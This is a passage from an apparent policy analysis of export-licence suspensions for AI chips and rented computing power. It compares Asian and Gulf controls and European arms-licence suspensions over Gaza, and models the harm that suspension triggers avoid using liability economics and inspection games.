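South Korea licenses strategic goods under its Foreign Trade Act, including unlisted goods that could contribute to weapons. The government can revoke a permit if the holder obtained it by fraud or if the international security situation changes. A separate law requires approval, or at least notification, for transfers abroad of "national core technologies" such as processes for making memory chips. South Korea did not join the Dutch and Japanese measures of 2023 on chipmaking equipment. In December 2024 the United States applied its controls on high-bandwidth memory,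 the fast memory used with AI chips, to foreign-made products, including those of Samsung and SK hynix, two of the three main producers. South Korea had not adopted these controls itself.

The November 2026 rule had a similar effect on foundries. BIS announced it on 16 November, and by 19 November Samsung and TSMC had told Chinese customers that they would stop some shipments until US licences were in place. 박 (2026), in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*, cites a Financial Times report naming ByteDance and Baidu's chip unit, Kunlun, as Samsung's customers. The companies did not stop all shipments to these customers, and the scale of the halt is unconfirmed. Reuters reported that TSMC held orders covered by the rule on processes of 16 nanometres or below.

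이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, describes screening by approved packaging companies as a fast track. BIS has sharply narrowed this route to stop Chinese companies from ordering through shell companies in third countries, and Korean packaging firms may lose work as a result.

The rule has also affected ordinary products, because phones, televisions and cars contain 16-nanometre chips, which foundries have made for about ten years. TSMC also paused shipments to some designers outside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. An industry source quoted in the Financial Times expected BIS to license phone chips but warned that the delay could disrupt production considerably.

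Holland & Knight note that designers headquartered in Taiwan or certain close partner countries can qualify as "authorized". Israeli designers cannot qualify and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually. An allied government can do little about this quickly, because a foundry that relies on American tools has to obey the American rule even if its own government has approved the order.

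### Malaysia, Singapore and the Emirates

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting American high-performance AI chips, or moving them through the country, needed a permit. The ministry relied on a provision of the Strategic Trade Act 2010 that covers goods not on the official control list. A company must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance if it knows or reasonably suspects that somebody will misuse the goods. The ministry said the measure would close a gap while it considered adding the chips to the list.

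The permit system covers only the movement of chips. If 1,000 H200s stay in a Malaysian data centre and a company in Beijing rents them, nobody needs a Malaysian permit. Smugglers are also unlikely to report suspicions about their own shipments 30 days in advance. But the requirement lets Malaysian officers charge a local offence when they find undeclared chips at a port, which they could not do when only American law prohibited the shipment.

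Singapore's government told parliament in February 2025 that it enforces internationally agreed export controls but has no legal duty to enforce those of a single country, such as the United States, though it expects companies not to use Singapore to evade them. It added that deliveries to Singapore made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia billed much larger sales to customers there, so most of the chips they bought went elsewhere and never passed through Singapore's customs.

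That same month, prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to server suppliers about who would finally receive the equipment. The home affairs minister said the servers, worth about $390 million, had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, and that investigators did not yet know whether Malaysia was their final destination. A fraud charge suits such a case because prosecutors don't have to settle whose export controls apply. But they must show that a false statement deceived the supplier, so the charge fails if the supplier never asked about the end user or was part of the scheme. The end-user statements that BIS demands from exporters can therefore provide the evidence for a prosecution in another country.

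The United Arab Emirates has its own law on sensitive goods, but the important terms are in its agreements with the United States. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, under security assurances that both governments supported. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. In May 2025 the two governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The Emirates promised to align its national security rules with those of the United States and to protect American technology from diversion. American companies were to operate the data centres and manage the cloud services.

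In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that the company met strict security and reporting requirements. At 54,000 TPP each, that is

35,000 × 54,000 = 1.89 billion TPP

or about 119,000 H200s. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited the whole country to 790 million TPP over three years before any increase. Washington had replaced a ceiling on quantity with terms on who runs the chips, and allowed one company more than twice the old national quota.

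A suspension is more effective when an American company operates the chips. If BIS learned that a tenant in Abu Dhabi was working for a Chinese military laboratory, it could order an American cloud company to close the account that day, although the chips would stay where they were. BIS would have less control over capacity that G42 runs itself. It would depend on G42's reports and on the company's wish for further deliveries, which should be strong while the campus is still growing. The Emirates also promised in the 2025 deal to invest in American data centres. Like the government's share of H200 revenue, this promise gives Washington a reason not to suspend.

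### How far other governments act independently

Van Leeuwen told parliament that the Netherlands had set its licence requirement independently and was not targeting China. The 2023 order justifies the requirement on grounds of Dutch and allied security, and he cited Dutch military intelligence on China's interest in lithography expertise. The case that Washington drove the policy rests mostly on timing and press reports. The Dutch and Japanese measures followed the first American chip controls by less than a year, after talks among the three governments. The 2019 block and the revoked licence both came amid reported American pressure, and the 2024 extension fitted an American rule that gave the Dutch government a reason to act. Both accounts can be true, because a government can share an ally's concern but act on it only under pressure from that ally.

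In 2026 members of both parties in the US Congress backed the MATCH Act, a bill that would bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China and put up to $9 billion of its sales at risk, according to IO+. The bill gives allied governments a deadline of 150 days. In November the Dutch government formally rejected the bill and said it preferred to judge licences case by case, IO+ reports. It has accepted American aims for the newest machines but refused a general ban and a foreign timetable. The EU's decision to list equipment without waiting for Russia's agreement suggests that European governments want controls that would outlast a change of policy in Washington.

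The hosting countries have less independence. Malaysia's permit rule applies to American chips, so Washington's policy largely determines its scope, and the Emirates accepted Washington's terms in exchange for supply. Samsung and TSMC stopped shipments because of an American rule, without an order from Seoul or Taipei. But a government that depends on American supply can still pass the rule Washington wants and assign few officers to enforce it, which outsiders would find hard to detect.

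### Where gaps weaken a US suspension

Buyers can replace what a suspension takes away. The net reach of a suspension is

share of the harm stopped × (1 − share replaced from elsewhere)

Suspending the Thai operator's licence after 600 of its 1,000 chips had arrived blocked the other 400, a reach of 40 per cent. If the operator replaced a quarter of the missing computing power with Huawei chips or capacity rented in Europe, the net reach would fall to 30 per cent. ASML machines already in China help to make Huawei's chips, so Dutch decisions about parts and servicing for those machines affect how much a US suspension of H200 sales would achieve.

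Buyers can also stock up before a control begins. The Dutch government published its order on 30 June 2023, two months before it took effect, and ASML could ship under licence until the end of the year. China, usually ASML's third-largest market, became its largest in the third quarter, with 46 per cent of sales, according to ThePrint. Some of those sales may have filled a backlog of older orders.

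The widest legal gap is in rented computing power. If BIS wanted a Frankfurt data centre to close a Chinese company's account, German authorities would have no clear basis for ordering it. BIS would have to rely on the provider's need for more American chips, and a European court might not enforce a US penalty against a provider that no longer needed them.

The same problem affects listings. After BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List, foreign companies needed a US licence to supply it with items covered by US export controls, but Singapore had no equivalent list to stop a local landlord or electricity company from serving it. DayOne chose to leave because it feared for its loans and planned share sale. Governments could make such decisions less dependent on a company's finances by agreeing to review each other's suspensions within a fixed time. The EU's 10-day consultations are a modest version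 of this, though a member state can still let the export go ahead.

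## How European governments suspend arms licences

European governments have more experience of withdrawing licences for weapons than for chips, and have had to defend those decisions in parliament and in court. After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, Britain suspended some arms licences for Israel, Dutch judges ordered their government to stop exports of one kind of part, and Germany stopped granting certain new licences for about 15 weeks. The buyer's conduct was in dispute in all three cases.

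### When a government must refuse a licence

The Arms Trade Treaty covers conventional weapons such as tanks, combat aircraft, missiles and small arms, along with their ammunition and parts. It came into force in December 2014 and has 118 states parties, according to the status record in the United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty*. The three European countries have joined, but the United States has not. The text is in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Arms Trade Treaty* (2015).

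Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty prohibits a state from authorising a transfer if it knows at the time that the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. If Article 6 doesn't prohibit the transfer, Article 7 requires the state to assess whether the arms could undermine peace and security, and whether they could be used to commit or facilitate a serious violation of international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict). The state must consider ways of reducing the risk and refuse the licence if the remaining risk is "overriding", a word the treaty doesn't define. The British government reads Article 7 as allowing it to weigh the possible violations against the export's contribution to peace and security.

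EU member states also follow Common Position 2008/944, which contains eight criteria for military exports. Criterion Two obliges them to refuse a licence if there is a "clear risk" that the equipment "might be used" in serious violations of humanitarian law. Officials need not show that misuse is likely, and the criterion does not mention weighing the risk against benefits. Britain kept almost the same wording in its own licensing criteria after leaving the EU.

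The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/779* revised the criteria on 14 April 2025. Governments must also refuse a licence where there is a clear risk of serious gender-based violence, serious violence against women or children, or other serious human rights violations. They may grant licences only with "reliable prior knowledge of end use", and they may require buyers to accept checks after delivery. The criteria also apply to listed civilian goods and technology if there are serious grounds for believing that the end user will be the armed forces, the internal security forces or a similar body. A European exporter selling controlled chips to a foreign police force would therefore face the clear-risk test as well as the ordinary rules on dual-use goods.

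### New information after a licence

These rules are much weaker once a government has granted the licence. Under Article 7(7) of the treaty, a state that learns of relevant new information is only "encouraged to reassess the authorization". *EU common rules on the control of exports of military technology*, by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the EU added a similar provision to its Common Position in 2019. Steptoe complained that the provision made exporters less certain of their licences. The 2025 amendment left the provision unchanged.

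| Rules | When a state must refuse a licence | New information after the licence |
|---|---|---|
| Arms Trade Treaty | Knowledge that the buyer would commit the gravest crimes with the arms, or an overriding risk of serious harm | State encouraged to reassess |
| EU Common Position | Clear risk that the buyer might use the goods in serious violations | State encouraged to reassess |
| UK criteria | Clear risk, in almost the same words | Ministers apply the test to existing licences too |

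The treaty is firmer about diversion. Under Article 11, a state that detects a diversion must take appropriate measures, such as alerting other states or investigating. But a buyer that keeps its weapons and misuses them hasn't diverted anything, so only Article 7.7's encouragement to reassess applies. Saferworld's *Implementing Article 7.7 of the Arms Trade Treaty* found, from governments' own accounts, that governments apply the provision differently.

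### Britain's suspension of September 2024

British officials began reviewing arms licences for Israel on 9 October 2023, two days after Hamas's attack. On 18 December the trade secretary decided to keep them in force because there was "not at present a clear risk" of the kind described in the export licensing criteria, according to the UK government's *Summary Grounds of Defence* (2024). Officials reached the same conclusion in June 2024. In July, the month a Labour government took office, they decided that Israel was not committed to complying with humanitarian law. On 2 September the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, suspended about 30 of some 350 licences under the same test that had applied when the review began.

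Officials had collected reports from aid organisations, the UN, journalists and diplomats, and drew on a log of military incidents kept by an independent organisation, the Centre for Information Resilience. The UK government's *Summary of the IHL process, decision and the factors taken into account* (2024) sets out what they concluded:

- Israel could reasonably have done more to let aid into Gaza and distribute it.
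- There were credible claims that Israel had mistreated detainees, and it was still refusing the Red Cross access to places of detention without a satisfactory reason.
- It was not possible to reach a firm judgement on the allegations about air strikes and ground fighting. Officials would have needed to know the intended targets and the civilian harm that Israeli commanders expected, and such information was hard to obtain from Israel.

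The British government suspended licences for parts of F-16 fighters and drones, and for targeting equipment, mainly because of how Israel treated detainees and handled aid. It reasoned that these failings also cast doubt on Israel's attitude to the fighting. That evidence is indirect, and the government published no finding that a British part had contributed to a particular violation. But the test concerns what might happen, and requiring proof would reward buyers for withholding information. The foreign secretary, David Lammy, advised that a clear risk was "the only conclusion available to him".

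The test also limited the suspension. Officials gave Reynolds the option of suspending every licence for the Israeli military, including those for air-defence parts, but he declined after they told him that this would go beyond the criteria and send a political signal. Licences for trainer aircraft, some naval equipment and civilian goods such as food-testing chemicals remained in force, according to the UK government's *UK suspends around 30 arms export licences to Israel*.

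### The shared F-35 parts

The most disputed exception was for the F-35, a combat aircraft that Britain, the US and six other partner countries produce together. British companies send parts to assembly lines in the US, Italy and Japan, and to a shared store called the Global Spares Pool. Only the US contributes more than Britain, and British companies are the only suppliers of many essential parts. Israel buys the F-35 and can draw on the pool, but exporters generally can't tell which country will receive a part they send to it.

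Britain's 2024 suspension of arms licences covered F-35 parts going directly to Israel, but the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, exempted parts for the shared international pool. According to the UK government's *Statement from the Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (2024), Britain could not stop licensing parts for Israel's use "without prejudicing the entire global F35 programme", including its role in NATO. If Israel took one in every 20 parts from the pool and Britain stopped supplying the pool, 95 per cent of the withheld parts would have gone to other air forces, while Israel could keep drawing on the existing stock until it ran out.

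The June 2026 order to Anthropic posed a similar problem, and everybody lost access because the company couldn't identify its foreign users. Britain instead exempted the F-35 pool, probably because stopping it would have harmed its own air force and those of its allies. Amnesty International UK called the exemption a "blank cheque", since Israel was using F-35s extensively in Gaza. The government argued that Israel did not depend on them to continue the war.

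A suspension of parts for new aircraft would also have been slow to take effect. An F-35 takes about three years to build, so aircraft that Israel ordered after September 2024 were unlikely to arrive before late 2027.

### The High Court's ruling in Al-Haq

Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, had sued the government in December 2023 for not suspending licences. After the September decision, it challenged the F-35 exemption instead. The High Court ruled against Al-Haq on 30 June 2025 (Males and Steyn, 2025).

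Al-Haq argued that the exemption broke the Arms Trade Treaty, the Geneva Conventions and the Genocide Convention. Parliament had not made the relevant treaty duties part of domestic law, so an English court would not ordinarily apply them. Al-Haq replied that the licensing criteria brought them in, because ministers promise there to respect Britain's international obligations. The judges rejected this for three reasons:

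- The decision concerned defence and foreign relations, which are for ministers who answer to Parliament.
- Ministers had not applied the criteria to the F-35 parts. They had used a clause that allows exceptions to be announced to Parliament.
- Even if the court could consider the treaties, it should ask only whether the government's interpretation was "tenable", and it was.

Al-Haq also objected that ministers had carefully examined the consequences of suspending exports to the F-35 programme but had not estimated the likelihood or gravity of the harm in Gaza. The judges accepted that the evidence, some of which they heard in secret, contained no such estimate. But they held that ministers could reasonably believe that no estimate would have changed the outcome. The judges also accepted, on the evidence, that Britain had no realistic chance of getting its partners to stop supplying Israel.

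The Court of Appeal (2025) refused Al-Haq permission to appeal on 12 November 2025. The Campaign Against Arms Trade, a British pressure group, objected in *Court of Appeal refuses Al-Haq permission to appeal* (2025) that the government could not name a level of violations that would outweigh its reasons for the exemption. This is a serious weakness because, although ministers promised to keep the exemption under review, no new evidence from Gaza would oblige them to end it without a stated limit.

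### What the number of licences shows

Britain has since stopped more exports, mostly by refusing new applications. It first suspended 29 licences, then suspended or amended six more as information came in, according to *Britain widens arms embargo on Israel* (Rosenberg, 2026). By September 2026 there had been more than 80 suspensions and refusals, including more than 50 refusals. If the government had kept approving new applications, companies could have replaced a suspended licence with a new one for the same goods.

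On 8 September 2026 the UK government added another test, under which it refuses licences for goods that "materially contribute" to Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory. Eight days later the trade department said it had suspended no further licences, largely because it had already suspended the relevant ones over Gaza (Common Dreams, *UK's New Israel Sanctions Haven't Actually Suspended Any Weapons Transfers*). Eichner (2026) reports in *UK nearly triples blocked arms export licences to Israel* that parts for the F-35 pool remained largely exempt.

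Licence counts are a poor measure of what a suspension stops, because a company may never use its licence. Records that Channel 4 News obtained in 2026 show 67 active military licences associated with the Israeli government in July 2024, of which companies had used 25 since October 2023. A year later there were 55, of which companies had used ten since the change of government. *Secret UK Arms Files Reveal Wartime Exports and Unanswered Questions* (2026) reports these figures and notes that even a used licence may cover goods that ended up in another country. The combined value of the relevant licences rose from £164 million to about £498 million, but these are the maximum values that companies could export, and the later figure includes the F-35 programme.

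The records also raise doubts about how officials classified the goods. Ministers had counted 33 licences as covering trainer aircraft, which they regard as unconnected with the fighting, but only 16 of the licences in the records mentioned trainer aircraft and nothing else. The government says the documents give only a partial view of its assessments. The Foreign Office has also acknowledged that Israel uses its M-346 trainers to train fast-jet pilots, so even correctly classified licences raise the question of how indirect a contribution to the fighting can be and still count. BIS's exemption for recommender systems raises a similar question for chips.

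### The Dutch courts and the F-35 warehouse

The Netherlands hosts a regional warehouse for F-35 parts. It shipped parts directly to Israel under a standing licence from 2016. Dutch officials knew the destination, so they could stop deliveries to Israel without cutting off other air forces.

Oxfam Novib and two other Dutch organisations sued to stop the Netherlands from exporting F-35 parts to Israel. In December 2023 a district court in The Hague rejected the claim, leaving the decision to the government. On 12 February 2024 the appeal court found a clear risk that Israel would use its F-35s in serious violations of humanitarian law, and gave the state seven days to stop the exports. The government complied but appealed to the Supreme Court. In July 2024 a court refused to extend the ban to parts that the Netherlands sent to other countries, from which they might still reach Israel.

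The Dutch Supreme Court ruled on 3 October 2025 that the appeal judges should not have decided whether there was a clear risk, because that judgement belongs to the minister. But it ordered the minister to reassess the licence within six weeks and kept the export ban in force until then. The treaty and the Common Position only encourage governments to reassess a licence, whereas the court's order required it.

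Dutch judges did not always intervene. In November 2025 a Dutch court found a "serious risk" of genocide in Gaza, according to *Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports* by GLAN, a legal organisation that supported Al-Haq's case. The court still declined to impose a general ban on arms exports to Israel and left that policy to the government. The British and Dutch courts therefore differed less over who should judge the risk than over whether a court could make the government reassess it.

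### Germany's halt in 2025

On 8 August 2025, after Israel's security cabinet had approved a plan to take control of Gaza City, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, announced that Germany would, until further notice, approve no exports of military equipment that Israel could use in Gaza. Companies could generally keep delivering under existing licences, so the effect depended on how soon deliveries to Israel would need new ones.

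The government announced on 17 November that the halt would end a week later, 108 days after it began. It cited the ceasefire that had started on 10 October, and it returned to judging each application separately. Merz set no condition for ending the halt when he imposed it.

Courts played little part. In April 2024 the International Court of Justice declined Nicaragua's request to order Germany to stop its exports. In November 2025 a Berlin court dismissed claims by Palestinians against earlier German approvals.

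### The terms of reinstatement

The British government said in September 2024 that its assessments could change "to allow reinstatement of these licences", and mentioned food and medical supplies and the treatment of detainees, which are close to its reasons for the suspension. It did not say how much aid would be enough, or whether Red Cross visits to detainees would lead it to restore any licence. In 2026 the foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the newer restrictions would last "as long as the occupation persists". This condition is clearer, though Israel is unlikely to meet it soon.

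Germany's eventual reason for lifting its halt was easy to check, because anyone can see whether a ceasefire is holding. But a ceasefire is little evidence of whether an army will respect humanitarian law when fighting resumes. Aid deliveries and access to prisoners are better evidence, but they are harder to measure and easier to dispute. A government could combine both kinds of evidence by setting a review date and listing in advance the facts it will examine. The buyer would then know what to change, and outsiders could see whether the government had lifted the suspension for an unrelated reason, such as a trade deal.

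### Comparing weapons with chips and computing

British ministers suspended licences over a pattern of conduct without tying it to a particular weapon, and an authority that licenses chips could do the same. It may never learn what a data centre computed, but it can find out whether the operator lied about its customers or turned inspectors away. Britain similarly counted Israel's refusal to admit the Red Cross against it. The EU criteria support similar reasoning about internal repression, since officials may rely on evidence that the buyer has already used similar equipment to repress people. If a police force had used rented servers to track dissidents, that would be evidence against selling it chips.

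The comparison between arms and chips is weaker on evidence. Air strikes leave ruins, casualties and witnesses, which aid organisations and journalists record. British officials had all this material and still could not reach a firm judgement on how Israel was fighting. A military laboratory that trains a model on rented chips leaves an electricity bill and some log files, which the operator controls. An authority that waited for comparable evidence before suspending a chip licence would probably never act.

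Suspensions also affect weapons and chips differently after delivery. Combat aircraft need a steady supply of spare parts, so withholding parts can gradually ground a fleet unless the buyer can get them from a shared pool. Chips already in a data centre depend much less on their supplier.

Britain's licences all concerned one government and numbered about 350, few enough that a minister, Stephen Doughty, said he had personally gone through every one. Chip exporters sell to companies whose tenants and owners can change within months, so no single judgement about a buyer's attitude would cover them all.

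## When a suspension trigger can replace prior assessment

The harm a suspension trigger prevents depends on how quickly the authority finds misuse and acts on it, and on how much of the harm then stops. A small model combines these two factors to estimate the harm prevented, for comparison with a prior assessment. All its numbers are illustrative.

### A model of the harm avoided

Suppose an authority grants a licence to a buyer who may or may not misuse it.

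- *T* is the length of the licence in years.
- *p* is the probability that the buyer misuses the licence. For simplicity, a buyer who does so starts on the first day.
- *h* is the harm that the misuse causes each year.
- *λ* (lambda) is the yearly rate at which the authority finds misuse and suspends the licence. At a rate of 0.2 this would take five years on average, and at a rate of 1 it would take one year.
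- *r* is the reach of the suspension, from 0 (it stops none of the continuing harm) to 1 (it stops all of it).

The chance that misuse is still continuing unchecked after *t* years is e^(−*λt*), where e is about 2.718. Adding up these chances over the whole licence gives *D*, the average number of years that misuse runs before the licence is suspended or expires:

*D* = (1 − e^(−*λT*)) ÷ *λ*

Without a trigger, the expected harm is *p* × *h* × *T*. With one, the misuse does its full harm for *D* years, and a share 1 − *r* of it continues for the remaining *T* − *D* years. The trigger therefore avoids

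*p* × *h* × *r* × (*T* − *D*)

Dividing by the expected harm gives the share avoided, *r* × (1 − *D* ÷ *T*), which does not depend on *p* or *h*. For a five-year licence, this share varies widely across three cases.

| Case | Reach (*r*) | Rate (*λ*) | Years of misuse (*D*) | Share of harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.16 | 4% |
| Rented computing power | 0.9 | 1 | 0.99 | 72% |
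| Released model weights | 0 | any | depends on *λ* | none |

The first row assumes that all the chips have arrived, so a suspension stops only spare parts and support. The rate in that row corresponds to the four to five years a BIS investigation usually takes. In the second row, a provider needs a year on average to notice the misuse and then closes the account. In the third, the developer has sent out the weights and cannot get them back.

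For installed chips, the reach of a suspension matters more than the speed of detection. If BIS doubled its detection rate to 0.4, the share of harm avoided would rise only from about 4 to 6 per cent. Even if BIS found every case of misuse on the first day, suspension would avoid only 10 per cent of the harm.

An authority can avoid more of the harm by spreading out deliveries. Suppose the chips arrive evenly over the five years, the harm is proportional to the number installed, and a suspension stops only future deliveries. At the same slow rate of 0.2, the trigger avoids 1 − 2 ÷ e, or about 26 per cent of the harm. However, honest buyers wait longer for their chips.

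A prior assessment that turns away a share *s* of the buyers who would misuse the licence avoids the same share of the harm, because those buyers never receive anything. The trigger can replace the assessment only if *r* × (1 − *D* ÷ *T*) is at least *s*. For installed chips, an assessment does better than the trigger if it spots one in 25 of these buyers. For rented computing power, it would have to spot nearly three in four, which would be hard for officials who see only the buyer's papers. Using both avoids a share *s* + (1 − *s*) × *r* × (1 − *D* ÷ *T*) of the harm. If the assessment spots half of these buyers, adding the trigger raises the share of harm avoided from 50 to 52 per cent for installed chips and to 86 per cent for rented computing power.

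### The cost of suspending honest buyers

An authority sometimes suspends a buyer who has done nothing wrong. Suppose that 20 per cent of buyers would misuse a licence and that each year of misuse does $10 million of harm, so the expected harm over five years is $10 million per licence. Suppose also that each year of honest use is worth $10 million, and that the authority wrongly suspends 5 per cent of honest buyers each year and never lifts these suspensions.

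For rented computing power, the suspension trigger avoids $7.2 million of harm per licence and costs honest buyers $4.1 million. For installed chips, it avoids $0.37 million of harm and costs honest buyers $0.46 million, so it costs more than the harm it avoids.

If the authority reverses each wrongful suspension within three months, the cost for rented computing power falls from $4.1 million to about $0.45 million. Without such quick reversals, acting on weaker evidence can cost more than the harm it avoids. For example, if the authority doubled its rate from 1 to 2 but tripled its wrongful suspensions, it would avoid another $0.9 million of harm but cost honest buyers another $6.5 million.

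Commerce lifted its June suspension order to Anthropic after 18 days, but the order had applied to every customer. A speaker quoted in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) complained that Canadians had lost access to the models while chips could still reach China through loopholes.

Officials also make mistakes in prior assessments. If they wrongly refuse one in ten honest buyers, those buyers lose all five years of value, an average of half a year's value per honest applicant. Wrongful suspensions of rented computing power that are never lifted cause about the same loss.

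### When the threat of suspension deters

A suspension trigger applies to buyers who misuse their licence, but it may also deter some buyers from misusing it. A tempted buyer will compare the gain from misuse with the loss from a suspension.

On the numbers above, a customer who rents computing power and misuses it gains from the misuse for the equivalent of 1.4 years out of five, and loses 3.6 years of lawful use. Misuse leaves the customer worse off if a year of lawful use is worth more than about 39 per cent of what a year of misuse brings. The threat of suspension would therefore probably deter many commercial customers without any fine. It would not deter a front company set up to train a model for a military laboratory, because the company has no lawful business to lose.

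The owner of installed chips keeps the equivalent of 4.8 years of gains from misuse and loses less than a fifth of a year of lawful use. If lawful use and misuse are worth the same each year, deterring a buyer who has a 63 per cent chance of being caught within five years would take an additional loss of more than seven years' gains. That loss would have to come from fines or the refusal of future sales, and the United States can seldom collect a fine in China.

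This is the main point of *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026), a memo by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. The memo notes that the H200 has no "kill-switch", and that a company able to buy hundreds of thousands of chips in one transaction may not need any more. BIS has partly addressed this concern by approving only a small part of what Alibaba asked for. Alibaba therefore still has a good deal to gain from staying on good terms with the American authorities. Rationing preserves the threat of suspension because buyers remain short of chips.

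The threat also fails if buyers expect to be cut off even if they comply. The H20 letter of April 2025 contained no accusation against a particular buyer, and in November 2026 Nvidia stopped its H200 shipments, including those to customers with valid licences. A Chinese company that saw both might conclude that compliance does little to secure its supply. A trigger deters best when buyers can see that complying protects their supply.

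If the threat deters a share *q* of would-be misusers, the share of harm avoided becomes *q* + (1 − *q*) × *r* × (1 − *D* ÷ *T*). With *q* at 0.3, the figure for installed chips rises from 4 to 33 per cent, nearly all of it from deterrence. Nobody has measured *q* for chip licences, and so few licensed H200s reached China that there is little experience to estimate it from.

### What the model leaves out

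The model's most serious omission is lasting gains from early use. It treats harm as a steady flow that stops with the misuse, but a customer who has copied out a trained model no longer needs the account. Suppose the training run takes 100 days and all the harm comes from finishing it. A provider with a detection rate of 1 a year has only a 24 per cent chance of closing the account before the run ends, so the trigger avoids about 24 per cent of the harm, a third of what the second case suggests. A detection rate that is adequate against a customer who needs daily access to run a surveillance system can therefore be poor against one who wants to train a model once.

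The model also assumes that a bad buyer is bad from the start. This favours prior assessment, because in practice a respectable operator may later change hands or take on new customers.

The rate *λ* depends on how people behave as well as on instruments. A buyer who expects inspections will hide misuse better. Officials who know about misuse may also delay acting, as they did over Megaspeed. If a trade truce stops officials from acting, *λ* is effectively zero no matter how good the inspections are.

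Replacement from other suppliers reduces *r*, as the earlier calculation of net reach showed. Finally, the model multiplies harm by probability, so a small chance of a disaster can count the same as a large chance of a minor harm. An authority that fears an irreversible harm, such as a biological weapon, will reasonably want to assess the buyer first, even if the trigger looks better on average.

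### The economics of acting before or after harm

Economists have long studied a similar choice between regulating a dangerous activity in advance and making people pay for the harm afterwards. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four considerations that determine which works better, and each has a counterpart in export licensing.

1. **Who knows more about the risk.** Later liability works better if private parties understand the risk better than officials do. A data-centre operator knows its customers far better than BIS does, which favours a trigger. But the operator also has a reason to keep that knowledge to itself.
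2. **Whether the party could pay for the harm.** A company that could not pay in full has too little reason to take care, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. A new server assembler with an empty office has almost nothing to lose, and no fine would make good a military advantage.
3. **Whether the party might escape a claim.** Misuse inside a Chinese data centre is hard to detect, and American courts have little power there. This counts strongly in favour of assessing buyers in advance.
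4. **Administrative cost.** Regulation imposes costs on every applicant, while liability imposes them mainly after something goes wrong. If honest buyers greatly outnumber dishonest ones, a trigger is cheaper to run.

Shavell concluded that society does well to leave ordinary accidents mainly to liability and to regulate large hazards to health and the environment directly. Chips sold to China belong with the large hazards on the second and third considerations. Rented computing power falls in between, because the provider is usually a real business with money to lose and can close the customer's account.

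A suspension trigger is weaker than the liability in Shavell's analysis unless the authority adds penalties, because damages compensate the victim, while a suspension only prevents some of the future harm.

*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) turns the argument into a formal model of accidents. Regulation falls short because the regulator lacks perfect information, and liability falls short because injurers may escape a claim or be unable to pay in full. Neither is always better, and using both generally leaves society better off. The calculation for combined use also favours using both for export licences, but adding a trigger to an assessment of chip buyers gains only 2 points, which hardly justifies spending much on the trigger. For rented computing power the combination is worth much more, and the authority could ask fewer questions at the start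 because it can correct more of its mistakes later.

### Inspection games

The model treats the detection rate as fixed, but inspectors and buyers react to each other. Game theorists study this as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources checks that someone obeys rules they have a reason to break (von Stengel 2014). *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir 2002) traces the field to the analysis of arms control in the 1960s. Economists and mathematicians have since applied it to auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

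A simple version shows how much inspection deterrence requires. Suppose a buyer gains *g* from misuse if nobody checks and loses *L* if somebody does. Misuse stops paying once the chance of a check reaches

*g* ÷ (*g* + *L*)

If a buyer would lose nine times as much from being caught breaking the licence conditions as it would gain from breaking them, a 10 per cent chance of a check is enough to deter it. If the loss equals the gain, the chance must be 50 per cent, and if the buyer has nothing to lose, even a check that is sure to happen barely deters it. Checks can also miss violations, which raises the chance of a check needed to deter the buyer.

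The inspector's side of the game shows a less obvious problem with installed chips. Let *c* be the cost of a check and *H* the harm still to come, of which a suspension would stop *r* × *H*. The inspector gains from a check only if the probability of misuse is at least

*c* ÷ (*r* × *H*)

When misuse is too rare to justify the cost of a check, the inspector checks less often, and misuse rises until checking is worth the cost again. If a check costs $100,000 and the harm is $10 million, misuse settles at about 1 per cent when the reach is 0.9 and at 10 per cent when it is 0.1. A low reach therefore makes each detection less useful and gives the authority less reason to look. Commerce officials in the 1990s who never made a short-notice visit may have been behaving as the model predicts.

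An inspector can avoid this problem by announcing an inspection rate and committing to it, a strategy that Avenhaus and colleagues call leadership. If the rate is slightly above the level at which misuse stops being worthwhile, a rational buyer complies. The commitment is hard to keep because the inspectors will then find almost nothing, and a budget committee may ask why it pays for them. An authority could make the commitment firmer by writing the rate into the licence and charging the buyer for the visits.

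Timing also matters when visits are scarce. Von Stengel builds on a game by Melvin Dresher in which an inspector has to spread a few inspections over time. In a version with one visit in two years, the inspector gains 1 for a detected violation and loses 1 for a missed one, and the buyer can violate at most once. The inspector's best plan is to visit in the first year with a probability of only one third. After the visit, the buyer knows that no other will follow, which is why the inspector should usually hold it back. Even with this plan, the inspector has an average loss of one third.

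*Timely inspection and deterrence* defines a "critical time", the longest interval within which inspectors must detect illegal activity if the agreement is to achieve its purpose. For the 100-day training run, the critical time is 100 days, so an annual inspection would usually come too late. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) ranks the inspector's aims, first to deter illegal activity and then, if it happens anyway, to detect it with the highest probability and as soon as possible. BIS's licences focus mainly on who may use the chips, and no published H200 condition sets a deadline for detecting a violation.

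### What counts as misuse

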